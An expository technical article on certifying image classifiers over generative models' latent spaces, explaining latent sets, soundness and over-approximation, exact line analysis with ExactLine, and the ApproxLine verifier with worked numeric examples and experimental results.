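# Robustness certification over the latent spaces of generative models

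## What does it mean to certify a classifier over a generator's latent space?

Robustness certification, a part of formal verification, produces mathematical proofs about how neural networks behave. Most commonly, the network is an image classifier, and the proof shows that the classifier gives the same label to every image in a chosen set of variations on a starting image. Certification over a latent space extends this to variations that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a head turning or fog thickening. A second neural network, a generative model, produces the varied images from short vectors of numbers, and the proof covers a chosen set of these vectors.

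The ordinary case needs only a little notation. A classifier computes a score $s_i(x)$ for each class $i$ of an image $x$, and its answer $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score. Take an image $x$ with label $y$, and around it the pixel-norm ball

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

With $p = \infty$, the ball contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. A verifier program must prove that $s_y(x') - s_i(x') > 0$ for every $x'$ in the ball and every class $i$ other than $y$. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) set up the problem in nearly this form in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Testing individual images cannot prove this inequality for the whole ball, because a search that finds no counterexample may have missed one.

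Norm balls in pixel space suit invisible noise but are a poor fit for changes in pose, weather or hairstyle. For example, if a sharp edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels it crosses change from 0 to 1, the full range. An $\ell_\infty$ ball that contains the shifted image needs $\epsilon = 1$, which makes it contain every possible image. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label is robust over that ball. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out more generally that a ball wide enough for large variations also contains many unrealistic images. Buzhinsky (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, describes the perturbations inside small balls as unlikely to arise naturally.

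Resistance to pixel noise also does not seem to carry over to larger changes. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) compared classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under attacks that alter an image through a generative model. Classifiers adversarially trained in pixel space were more prone to large losses of accuracy than those with standard training. Buzhinsky likewise found that resistance to such attacks was associated with a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but not with its conventional adversarial robustness. Both results come from attacks, which can find failures but cannot prove that a classifier is robust.

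Some visible changes to an image have formulas. A rotation or a change of brightness depends on one or two parameters, so a verifier can place the formula in front of the classifier and check a range of angles or brightness levels. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of snow on a street sign, which has no simple formula. A head turning in three dimensions has no simple formula either, and it reveals parts of the face that the original photograph does not show.

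### Generators, encoders and latent codes

A generator $G$ is a network that maps a vector $z$, the latent code, to an image $G(z)$. The space of codes is the latent space. An encoder $E$ maps an image to a code, and a network that joins the two is an autoencoder, where the generator is called the decoder. The codes can be very short. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, produced 64-by-64-pixel faces from codes of 32 or 64 numbers. In a well-trained model, nearby codes tend to give similar images, and some directions in the latent space correspond to a recognisable attribute. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) cites earlier work that found such directions for body pose, facial expression and the orientation of beds and cars. Researchers find these directions by looking at the images rather than deriving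 them from a theorem.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains encoder and decoder together. For each image the encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes, usually a mean and a spread for each coordinate. Training maximises a quantity that Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, write as

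$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)].$$

The left term rewards decoded images that resemble the input, and the right term penalises codes whose distribution differs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, often a standard Gaussian. The two terms trade off against each other, and a decoded image normally differs somewhat from the original.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator draws its codes from a fixed distribution. The basic design has no encoder, so starting from a particular photograph requires adding one or searching for a corresponding code.

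Every layer of a normalising flow is invertible, so running the flow backwards gives the exact code of any image, apart from rounding error. Invertibility also makes it possible to train the flow by maximising the exact likelihood of the data. However, a code has as many numbers as the image, so the verifier's input is no shorter.

### The property and the sets it ranges over

Choose a set $Z$ of codes, the latent set. The property to prove is

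$$f(G(z)) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

The generator and the classifier form one composed network whose input is the latent code, so the verifier's task becomes an ordinary verification problem for that network. Parameshwaran and Wang, who apply this construction to steering networks, report that the short input greatly reduces computation. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that the construction also adds computation, because the input set now has to pass through the generator as well as the classifier. Both effects are real, and the second can be large. In the face experiments of Mirman and colleagues, the generator has 74,128 neurons and the facial-attribute detector has 24,676, so the generator contains about three quarters of the composed network's neurons.

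Everything else depends on $Z$. The smallest of the usual choices is a segment between two codes $e_1$ and $e_2$,

$$Z = \{e_1 + \alpha(e_2 - e_1) : 0 \le \alpha \le 1\}.$$

If $e_1$ encodes a photograph of a head and $e_2$ encodes its mirror image, the codes on the line segment between them tend to decode to intermediate poses. The segment is one-dimensional, however many dimensions the codes have.

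A range along chosen axes holds most coordinates of $E(x)$ fixed and lets the selected ones vary, each within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. Hanspal and Lomuscio also restrict the range to limits that contain most of the distribution of codes, so that the proof does not cover codes the decoder rarely received in training. This set makes sense only if training has tied each chosen coordinate to one attribute, which they do using labelled data.

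A ball around a code, $\{z : \|z - E(x)\| \le \epsilon\}$, lets every coordinate vary at once. It needs no labelled attribute but is much harder to certify. With 32-dimensional codes, the largest balls Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify had radius 0.01 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and at that radius they verified fewer than a tenth of their queries.

The last common choice is a ball whose centre and scale depend on the image. Wu and colleagues use a generator that takes the image $x$ as a second input, together with two networks $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ that output a mean and a spread in latent space. The resulting images are

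$$S(x) = \{G(x, \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta\}.$$

This is a learned perturbation set. For a fixed image, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are constants, so the verifier still works with an ordinary ball in $z$. But as Wu and colleagues note, the same $\delta$ corresponds to different amounts of change in different images and under different generators. Two certificates with equal radii therefore need not cover equally heavy snow.

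The latent region can also take other shapes. Parameshwaran and Wang divide the latent space into convex polytopes, one for each group of control actions, and *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) derives a guarantee over an ellipsoid stretched along attribute directions.

### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and a search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, although its "true" does not prove the property. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining network decisions, describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false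 negatives. In that description a positive is a certified property; if a positive is instead a detected violation, the two terms swap.

In practice, soundness comes first, as the scoring of the annual verifier competition shows. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

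Most sound verifiers use over-approximation, replacing the set of values a network can produce with a simpler set that contains all of them and possibly others. If the property holds on the larger set, it also holds on the true one. A failure on the larger set is inconclusive, because it may come from one of the extra values.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method of this kind, and small numbers show both its workings and its weakness. Let a code have two coordinates, $z_1 \in [0, 1]$ and $z_2 \in [-1, 1]$, and let an affine layer compute

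$$a_1 = 2z_1 - z_2 + 2, \qquad a_2 = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2.$$

The lowest value of $a_1$ comes from the lowest $z_1$ and the highest $z_2$, because $z_2$ has a negative weight. This gives $0 - 1 + 2 = 1$. The highest value is $2 + 1 + 2 = 5$. The same method gives $a_2 \in [-4, 2]$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then gives $h_1 \in [1, 5]$ and $h_2 \in [0, 2]$.

Suppose $h_1$ is the score of the correct class and $h_2$ the score of the only other class. The intervals guarantee only that the margin $h_1 - h_2$ is at least $1 - 2 = -1$, which cannot certify that the classification is correct. Yet the true margin never drops below 1. The score $h_1$ reaches its minimum of 1 only at $z = (0, 1)$, where $h_2 = 0$, and $h_2$ reaches its maximum of 2 only at $z = (1, 1)$, where $h_1 = 3$. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence and subtracts the maximum of $h_2$ from the minimum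 of $h_1$, although no single code produces both.

Splitting the problem recovers the lost precision. If we cut the range of $z_1$ into four equal parts and repeat the calculation on each, the guaranteed margin rises to 0.5 on every part, which completes the proof. This technique, called branch and bound, can make a method complete for ReLU networks, but the number of parts can grow very quickly. In a composed network, precision losses also accumulate through every layer of the generator before the classifier's first layer.

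In nearly all of this literature, soundness is defined for the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so its output depends on precision and on the order of operations. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the deployment environment, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. This shows that a deployed network can violate its certificate despite the proof, but because these were deliberate backdoors, they are little evidence of how often it happens in networks without one.

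### Deterministic, quantitative and statistical certificates

A deterministic certificate proves, without a confidence level, that the property holds for every code in the latent set. If even one code violates the property, no such certificate is possible.

A quantitative certificate gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the fraction of the latent set on which the property holds. Mirman and colleagues, whose verifier ApproxLine computes such bounds for segments, took the latent code of one face and moved it in the direction that adds a moustache. They proved that the attribute detector outputs "no beard" for a fraction of the codes on that path between 0.83522 and 0.83528. This fraction weights all points on the segment equally, but equal steps in latent space need not add equal amounts of moustache or reflect how often such faces occur.

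A statistical certificate comes from sampling and holds with a stated confidence below 100%. The simplest kind draws random codes, counts how often the property holds, and puts a confidence interval around the fraction; Mirman and colleagues ran this as a comparison at 99.99% confidence. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee of a different shape. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the code and returns the most probable label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the smoothed answer stays constant for every shift of the code up to length

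$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.13. The statistics enter because nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this to generated images of birds and everyday objects, using 1,000 samples per estimate and 95% confidence. They compared a standard classifier with one that first predicts human-readable concepts. On the everyday objects, both kept 100% accuracy under smoothing at every noise level and had nearly identical radii, so the certificates could not distinguish their robustness. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the unsmoothed one may still change its answer inside the radius. Zhang and colleagues also warn that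 real inputs may behave differently from the generated images they tested.

The word "probabilistic" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Mirman and colleagues use it for their guaranteed bounds on a fraction, where the probability is the quantity that the proof bounds. Zhang and colleagues use it for the guarantees of randomised smoothing, where the probability is the chance that the sampling gave a misleading result.

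### Which network is on trial

The central property involves both the generator and the classifier, so a proof or counterexample applies to the two together. Mirman and colleagues distinguish three purposes for the same calculation. It tests the classifier if the generator is trusted, and it tests the generator if the classifier is trusted, for instance by checking whether a decoder preserves a person's other attributes while it turns the head. If neither is trusted, it checks whether the two are consistent.

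The moustache example shows why the choice matters. The detector changes its answer about the beard on roughly a sixth of the path. It may be mistaking moustaches for beards, or the decoder may be drawing stubble along with the moustache, in which case the detector is right. Wu and colleagues recommend looking at the counterexample to decide which network failed. This works when verification fails, but a successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, and whether it has any bearing on real photographs depends on the generator's errors.

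## How can a straight line in latent space be analysed exactly?

A network built from affine layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and the network computes a single affine function on each. A segment between two latent codes passes through finitely many regions, and the points where it crosses from one to the next are called breakpoints. The output moves in a straight line between consecutive breakpoints, so the outputs at the breakpoints determine the output everywhere on the segment. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm, ExactLine, for finding the breakpoints. The paper's experiments don't involve a generator, but the algorithm works unchanged when the first half of the network is a decoder.

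### From one layer to the whole network

Affine layers, including convolutions, map a straight segment to a straight segment and add no breakpoints. A ReLU layer can bend it. Let $Q$ and $R$ be the vectors that reach the layer from the two ends of the segment. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, neuron $i$ receives $Q_i + \alpha(R_i - Q_i)$, which is zero at

$$\alpha_i = \frac{-Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}.$$

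If $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the neuron switches on or off at that point, and the algorithm cuts the segment there. Otherwise, the neuron stays on or off along the whole segment, and the algorithm makes no cut for it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that takes a person's age $a$ and income $m$, in thousands of dollars, and computes a loan-approval score $\text{ReLU}(-1.7a + m + 3)$ and a premium $\text{ReLU}(2a - 1.3m + 3)$. Suppose the input moves in a straight line from age 20 and income 30 to age 30 and income 50. The first neuron's input rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The second neuron's input falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at two thirds. These crossings divide the segment into three pieces. The approval score is zero until age 23 years and 4 months, and the premium is zero from 26 years and 8 months.

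In a deeper network, the algorithm applies the ReLU to every breakpoint, passes the results through the next affine layer, and treats each piece as a new segment with its own $Q$ and $R$. A breakpoint that appears in a late layer still corresponds to a specific latent code, because affine maps preserve ratios along a line. For example, a point 30% of the way along a piece after ten layers came from the point 30% of the way along that piece in latent space.

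On each piece, the margin $s_y - s_i$ between the correct class and any other is affine, so its minimum is at one of the piece's endpoints. If every margin is positive at every breakpoint, the classifier is correct on the whole segment. If some margin is negative at a breakpoint, that latent code is a counterexample. The method is therefore sound and complete for the segment. Solving for the points where a margin reaches zero inside a piece also gives the exact fraction of the path on which the property holds.

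This analysis is exact in real arithmetic, but the implementation uses floating-point numbers, which shift the breakpoints slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur found these errors small and unlikely to matter in practice, though the verdict would be uncertain if the margin were very close to zero.

### A generator with two pixels

A very small example is enough to defeat a large family of other verifiers. Let the code $t$ run from 0 to 1, and let a generator output two pixels,

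$$x_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2t), \qquad x_2 = \text{ReLU}(2t - 1).$$

The image starts at $(1, 0)$, passes through $(0, 0)$ at $t = 0.5$, and ends at $(0, 1)$. A classifier gives it the score

$$s = 0.25 - x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and a positive score is correct.

Both of the generator's neurons cross zero at $t = 0.5$, so the first layer cuts the path into two segments. At the three breakpoints, $x_1 - x_2$ equals 1, 0 and −1. It reaches zero only at the existing cut, so the classifier adds no new ones. The score is 0.25 at all three breakpoints and therefore along the whole path, so the proof requires only two segments.

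Suppose a verifier replaces the generated images with a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Boxes are convex, and so are the polyhedra and zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polyhedron) that many fast verifiers use. To be sound, the set must contain both endpoint images, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Because it is convex, it must also contain their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$. The generator never produces this image, but its score is $0.25 - 0.5 + 0 = -0.25$, so the verifier must fail, however tight its convex set is and however precisely it analyses the classifier. It could succeed only by splitting the range of $t$ first, since the images on each half of the path form a straight line.

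With photographs, the average of the endpoints is a double exposure. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) shows one in which a face and its mirror image are superimposed. A classifier has had no reason to learn the right answer on such an image. The paper gives this non-convexity as the reason most existing verifiers cannot handle generated images. This is a strong tendency, but it need not hold for every network, because a classifier may happen to answer correctly on all the blends as well.

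The experiments are consistent with the argument. Mirman and colleagues tested 100 pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and found that two zonotope verifiers could not prove anything, while exact analysis gave perfect answers. But zonotopes are looser than the tightest convex set, so precision lost in the decoder's layers may also explain some of the failure.

### The original experiments

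Sotoudeh and Thakur first applied ExactLine to ACAS Xu, a network that produces turning advice to help an aircraft avoid collisions. They varied the position of another aircraft, the intruder, along a line and computed the advice at every point. In one head-on scenario, they found a stretch of "strong left" inside a range of "weak left" that sampling the same line had missed. By combining many lines, they also found positions behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could trigger a weak left turn towards it.

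Their second use was integrated gradients, a method that attributes a network's prediction to its input features. For an output $F$, an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Users had approximated the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant on each piece that ExactLine finds, so the integral becomes a finite sum with one gradient per piece. The usual approximation had mean relative errors of about 25%, 24% and 45% against these exact values on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The usual rule for choosing the number of samples checks only that the attributions add up to roughly the right total, which can happen even when the individual values are wrong. The errors can be reduced without exact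 computation, since the trapezoidal rule came within 5% of the exact answer with 92 to 223 samples on average, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

The third experiment tested Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which assumes that a network is close to linear around each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an image to an adversarial version of it crossed many linear pieces. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the linear approximation was poor. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. Such networks should take less computation to analyse exactly, although it is unclear whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or the other way round.

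### How many pieces there can be

The cost of ExactLine depends on the number of pieces, which has a simple upper bound. Take one piece and a layer of $N$ ReLU neurons. Each neuron's input is affine along the piece, so it crosses zero at most once. The layer makes at most $N$ cuts and leaves at most $N + 1$ pieces. The next layer can do the same to each of these, and after $L$ layers the number of pieces is at most

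$$(N+1)^L.$$

This bound is polynomial in $N$ for a fixed number of layers, but exponential in $L$. Three layers of 100 neurons allow about a million pieces, and ten layers allow about $10^{20}$. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove a more general version for activations with $K$ breakpoints each, in which each layer contributes a factor of $KN + 1$. No smaller bound can hold in general for ReLU networks, because *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) constructs networks that reach it exactly, provided each layer has at least three neurons.

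Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, build on the polynomial part of this result. They represent changes such as rain, artistic style or closing eyes as segments in latent space, and report that this reduces the complexity of complete certification from exponential to polynomial. That reduction applies to the width of the layers. In the worst case the complexity is still exponential in depth, and placing a generator in front of the classifier adds depth. Their released code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, includes ExactLine as one of three certification frameworks.

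Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the bound. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) proved in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that in very wide, randomly initialised networks with a single input, the input to each neuron changes sign once on average over the real line, whichever layer the neuron is in. The expected number of pieces is then close to the number of neurons, or about 300 for three layers of 100 if we apply the result at that width. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) suggests that the same scaling persists through training, as long as the gradients and biases remain well behaved.

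The number of pieces was also manageable in the trained classifiers that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph, their three networks averaged 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces. Most neurons never switched along a given line. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their very large max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each window.

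### Why generators produce more pieces

A generator has to turn the straight line between two codes into a bent path of images, because a single straight piece would produce a cross-fade, with one picture fading out as the other fades in. When a head turns, the edge of the nose passes over a pixel, which darkens and then brightens again, and imitating this takes several straight pieces. Other pixels change at other moments and need their own breakpoints. With pieces of length $h$, the error in following a smooth curve shrinks like $h^2$, so a smoother imitation with a quarter of the error takes about twice as many pieces. In contrast, a classifier's answer should stay the same while the head turns.

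Mirman and colleagues therefore expect better generative models to produce more segments, and suggest treating the number of segments as a model's "generative resolution". More segments also make the rest of the analysis more work, because each straight piece of the image path enters the classifier separately and the classifier's layers can split it again.

Memory is the first limit on exact analysis, because the verifier stores a full vector of activations for every breakpoint. A 64-by-64 colour image alone has 12,288 numbers, or about 49 kilobytes in single precision. The finished images for around 250,000 breakpoints would therefore fill a 12-gigabyte graphics card, before counting any wider layer inside the decoder. A larger card would raise this limit. When Mirman and colleagues ran exact analysis on generated faces with a 12-gigabyte card, it frequently ran out of memory. It succeeded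 on handwritten digits, although the reported network sizes were almost the same, so network size does not explain the difference. The faces may need more pieces because they are more complicated images, but the two decoders also differed in training method and training time, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

### Planes and smooth activations

Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed extending their method from lines to regions of higher dimension, where the counts grow quickly. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* gives the standard formula: $n$ hyperplanes cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most

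$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with five neurons and two inputs, where the network has 12 regions. For a single layer of 100 neurons the maximum is 101 pieces on a line and 5,051 on a plane. Over a full 32-dimensional latent space, the size used for some of the face models, it exceeds $10^{26}$.

Finding the regions also becomes harder. On a line, one division determines where a neuron switches. In more dimensions, the verifier must check whether a neuron's boundary passes through a region at all. *AffineLens* (2026), which enumerates regions layer by layer inside a bounded polytope, models the computation this takes in terms of linear programs. Qi and colleagues enumerate regions exactly in two or more dimensions by moving from each region to its neighbours, but only for small, fully connected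 networks. It is therefore possible in principle to analyse a latent plane exactly for small models, but analysing a whole latent ball exactly is infeasible for generators of realistic size.

Smooth activations such as tanh curve the path, so a finite list of breakpoints can't describe it exactly. Tanh is not affine on any interval. Replacing it with a straight line on $[0, 1]$ leaves an error of up to 0.08. Using a separate line on each half reduces the error to about 0.02, and further subdivision reduces it more but never to zero. Many generators use tanh or sigmoid in their last layer to keep pixel values in range, which is enough to curve the path of images that the classifier receives. The verifier can leave out a softmax at the end of the classifier because it preserves the order of the scores.

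The restriction to piecewise-linear networks has also become more limiting as architectures have changed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern designs. Four of the image models it evaluates use the smooth functions GELU or SiLU, while ResNet101, an older design, is piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur planned to handle tanh and similar functions with linear over-approximations, which would keep the analysis sound but not complete.

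## How does ApproxLine scale the analysis of latent paths?

ApproxLine, the verifier that Mirman and colleagues introduced in their 2020 preprint, describes the possible activations at each layer as a union of line segments and boxes. When there are too many segments, it replaces some of them with boxes. This takes less memory than exact analysis, which keeps every straight piece of a path and can run out of memory on generated faces. It is also more precise than interval arithmetic, which stores only a single box and can prove very little.

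### Segments split and boxes do not

The analysis starts with one segment between two latent codes. At every layer, ApproxLine splits the segments exactly as ExactLine does, which loses nothing. Boxes go through the layer by interval arithmetic. Let a box have centre $c$ and radius $r$, where $r$ lists one radius per neuron. An affine layer with weights $M$ and biases $b$ turns it into a box with

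$$c' = cM + b, \qquad r' = r|M|,$$

where $|M|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on the two corners $c' - r'$ and $c' + r'$. The result is still one box, however many neurons the layer has.

Two relaxation operators reduce the number of regions. One replaces a segment with its bounding box, and the other replaces several boxes with a single box around all of them. Both can only enlarge the set, so ApproxLine stays sound whatever it relaxes. It does the same calculation as ExactLine if it never relaxes, and plain interval arithmetic if it boxes the initial segment.

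A box discards the relations between neurons, which can make a proof fail even when the box contains no extra images. In the two-pixel generator of the previous section, the path runs from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then to $(0, 1)$, and the score $0.25 - x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is 0.25 throughout. The bounding box of the first half has $x_1 \in [0, 1]$ and $x_2 = 0$, so it contains only the segment itself. But interval arithmetic treats $x_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, so it can only guarantee a score of at least $-0.75$. On the second half, both terms are 0, and the box gives the correct score of 0.25. ApproxLine would therefore prove the property if it boxed only the second half and fail if it boxed the first, although the two halves are equally long.

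Boxes lose more precision in wide layers. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs with weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and each input moves by 0.01 to either side of its midpoint along a short segment. The box gives the neuron a radius of $1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1$. If the signs are random, the contributions along the real segment mostly cancel, and the neuron moves by only about 0.03. Later layers can overestimate the range again, so a box formed early in the decoder must start very small to be useful at the end of the classifier.

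### Choosing which segments to merge

Mirman and colleagues choose the segments with a heuristic that has two parameters, a relaxation percentage $p$ between 0 and 1 and a clustering parameter $k$. It runs before each convolutional layer and only touches chains of connected segments with more than 1,000 nodes. On a chain with $t$ nodes, it works as follows:

1. Walk along the chain and turn each segment into its bounding box.
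2. Stop when the chain ends, when the walk has visited more than $t/k$ endpoints, or when the next segment is longer than the $p$-th percentile of segment lengths in the chain.
3. Merge the boxes from this walk into one, leave the next segment as it is, and start again after it.

If a chain has 20,000 nodes and $k = 100$, each box can absorb at most about 200 endpoints. With $p = 0.02$, only the shortest 2% of the segments, about 400, may become boxes, and the rest of the chain stays exact. With $p = 1$, every segment qualifies, and the chain shrinks to around 100 boxes with single segments between them. $p$ limits how much of the chain the verifier approximates in one pass, and $k$ limits how coarse each approximation is.

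Short segments are a sensible choice because their boxes are small and neighbouring ones lie close together. But length is only a proxy, because what matters is whether the box will later straddle the classifier's decision boundary, and the heuristic doesn't check this.

Mirman and colleagues start with the most precise setting that usually fits in memory and coarsen it when necessary, whereas many refinement schemes start with a coarse approximation and tighten it. They chose this order because their runs sometimes hit the memory limit but rarely the time limit. Each time the graphics card runs out of memory, they restart with a larger $p$ and a $k$ about 5% smaller. One schedule multiplies $p$ by 1.5 and another by 3, so a search that starts at $p = 0.02$ reaches $p = 1$ after ten restarts with the first schedule and four with the second. The settings they quote for these experiments are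 therefore starting values, and some results may come from coarser settings.

### How the weights give bounds on a fraction

To compute a quantitative certificate, ApproxLine gives each region a weight $\lambda$, the share of the latent path that leads into it. The initial segment has weight 1. When the verifier cuts a segment, it divides the weight among the pieces in proportion to their lengths. This is correct because codes spread evenly over the latent segment are also spread evenly over each piece. A box takes the weight of the segment it replaces, and a merged box gets the sum of the weights. A box's weight still gives the share of the path inside it, but the path's position within the box is lost.

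ApproxLine carries a set of possible distributions through the generator and then the classifier. A segment stands for the uniform distribution along it, and a box stands for every distribution that places all its mass inside the box. This is a form of probabilistic abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. Deterministic properties can be proved separately for the two networks and then combined. If every code on the path gives an image in some set, and the classifier is correct on all of that set, it is correct on the whole path. Percentages do not combine in this way, because a classifier may be right on 90% of a set of images under one distribution while the generator concentrates its images in the other 10%.

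At the output, let $\mathbb{D}$ be the set of acceptable outputs, and let $e$ be the total weight of the parts of segments that lie in $\mathbb{D}$. The guaranteed bounds are

$$l = e + \sum_{j \in \mathbb{L}} \lambda_j, \qquad u = e + \sum_{j \in \mathbb{U}} \lambda_j,$$

where $\mathbb{L}$ lists the boxes that lie entirely in $\mathbb{D}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ lists the boxes that overlap $\mathbb{D}$ at all. The difference $u - l$ is the combined weight of the boxes that overlap $\mathbb{D}$ without lying inside it. Segments add nothing to it, and neither do boxes that are clearly on one side of the boundary. ApproxLine can therefore approximate a large part of the path and still return a very narrow bound.

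The preprint's own example has two neurons, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The decoded path is a chain through the points

$$(1, 2),\ (-1, 3),\ (-1, 3.5),\ (1, 4.5),\ (3.5, 2),$$

and its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The first segment is more than four times as long as the second, yet they have equal weights because equal shares of the latent path produced them.

A ReLU sets negative values of $x_1$ to zero. The first and third segments cross $x_1 = 0$ at their midpoints, so the verifier cuts each of them in half. There are now six segments, through

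$$(1, 2),\ (0, 2.5),\ (0, 3),\ (0, 3.5),\ (0, 4),\ (1, 4.5),\ (3.5, 2),$$

with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The first five are short and close together. ApproxLine merges them into the box $[0, 1] \times [2, 4.5]$, which has weight 0.6, and keeps the last segment.

The preprint sends these regions through another layer, but a simpler test is enough to show how the bounds work. Let an output be acceptable if $x_2 > x_1$. In the box, $x_2$ is at least 2 and $x_1$ is at most 1, so the whole box passes. A point at fraction $\tau$ along the last segment is $(1 + 2.5\tau,\ 4.5 - 2.5\tau)$, which passes as long as $\tau < 0.7$. The segment therefore contributes $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, and the property holds on exactly $0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88$ of the path. Other choices of regions would have given these results:

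| Regions after the ReLU | Points to store | Bounds on the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Six segments (exact) | 7 | [0.88, 0.88] |
| One box and the last segment | 4 | [0.88, 0.88] |
| One box for the first five segments, another for the last | 4 | [0.6, 1] |
| One box around everything | 2 | [0, 1] |

The memory saving at this layer comes from merging. Replacing the last segment with a box saves no memory by itself, because a box and a segment each take two points, but it does mean the verifier doesn't have to make further cuts in later layers.

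Some earlier methods also produced probabilistic guarantees, but they relied on convex relaxations. Mirman and colleagues argue that one of these, PROVEN, could only give a lower bound of zero on a generated path, because its linear bounds would also have to cover nonsensical blends of the images.

### The experiments of 2020

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The generator was CycleAE, an autoencoder that Mirman and colleagues adapted from CycleGAN, a model designed to translate images from one style to another. CycleAE's decoder and the attribute detector together had nearly 99,000 neurons. Mirman and colleagues encoded 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same celebrity with the same labels. They then asked for what fraction of the path between the two codes the detector gives the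 same answer as at the start. They call this fraction attribute consistency and average it over attributes and pairs.

ApproxLine bounded the average to within 0.002 in under 30 seconds. A hybrid zonotope verifier was faster but proved nothing. Exact analysis and sampling took about as long as ApproxLine and returned much wider bounds.

Any method that ran out of memory or took longer than 60 seconds on a case received the bound $[0, 1]$. When exact analysis finishes, its bound has zero width apart from rounding, so its average width measures how often it failed. One failure in 100 pairs would have added 0.01 to ApproxLine's average width, so ApproxLine must have finished every pair to average less than that. The comparison with exact analysis therefore shows which method can finish within a minute on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

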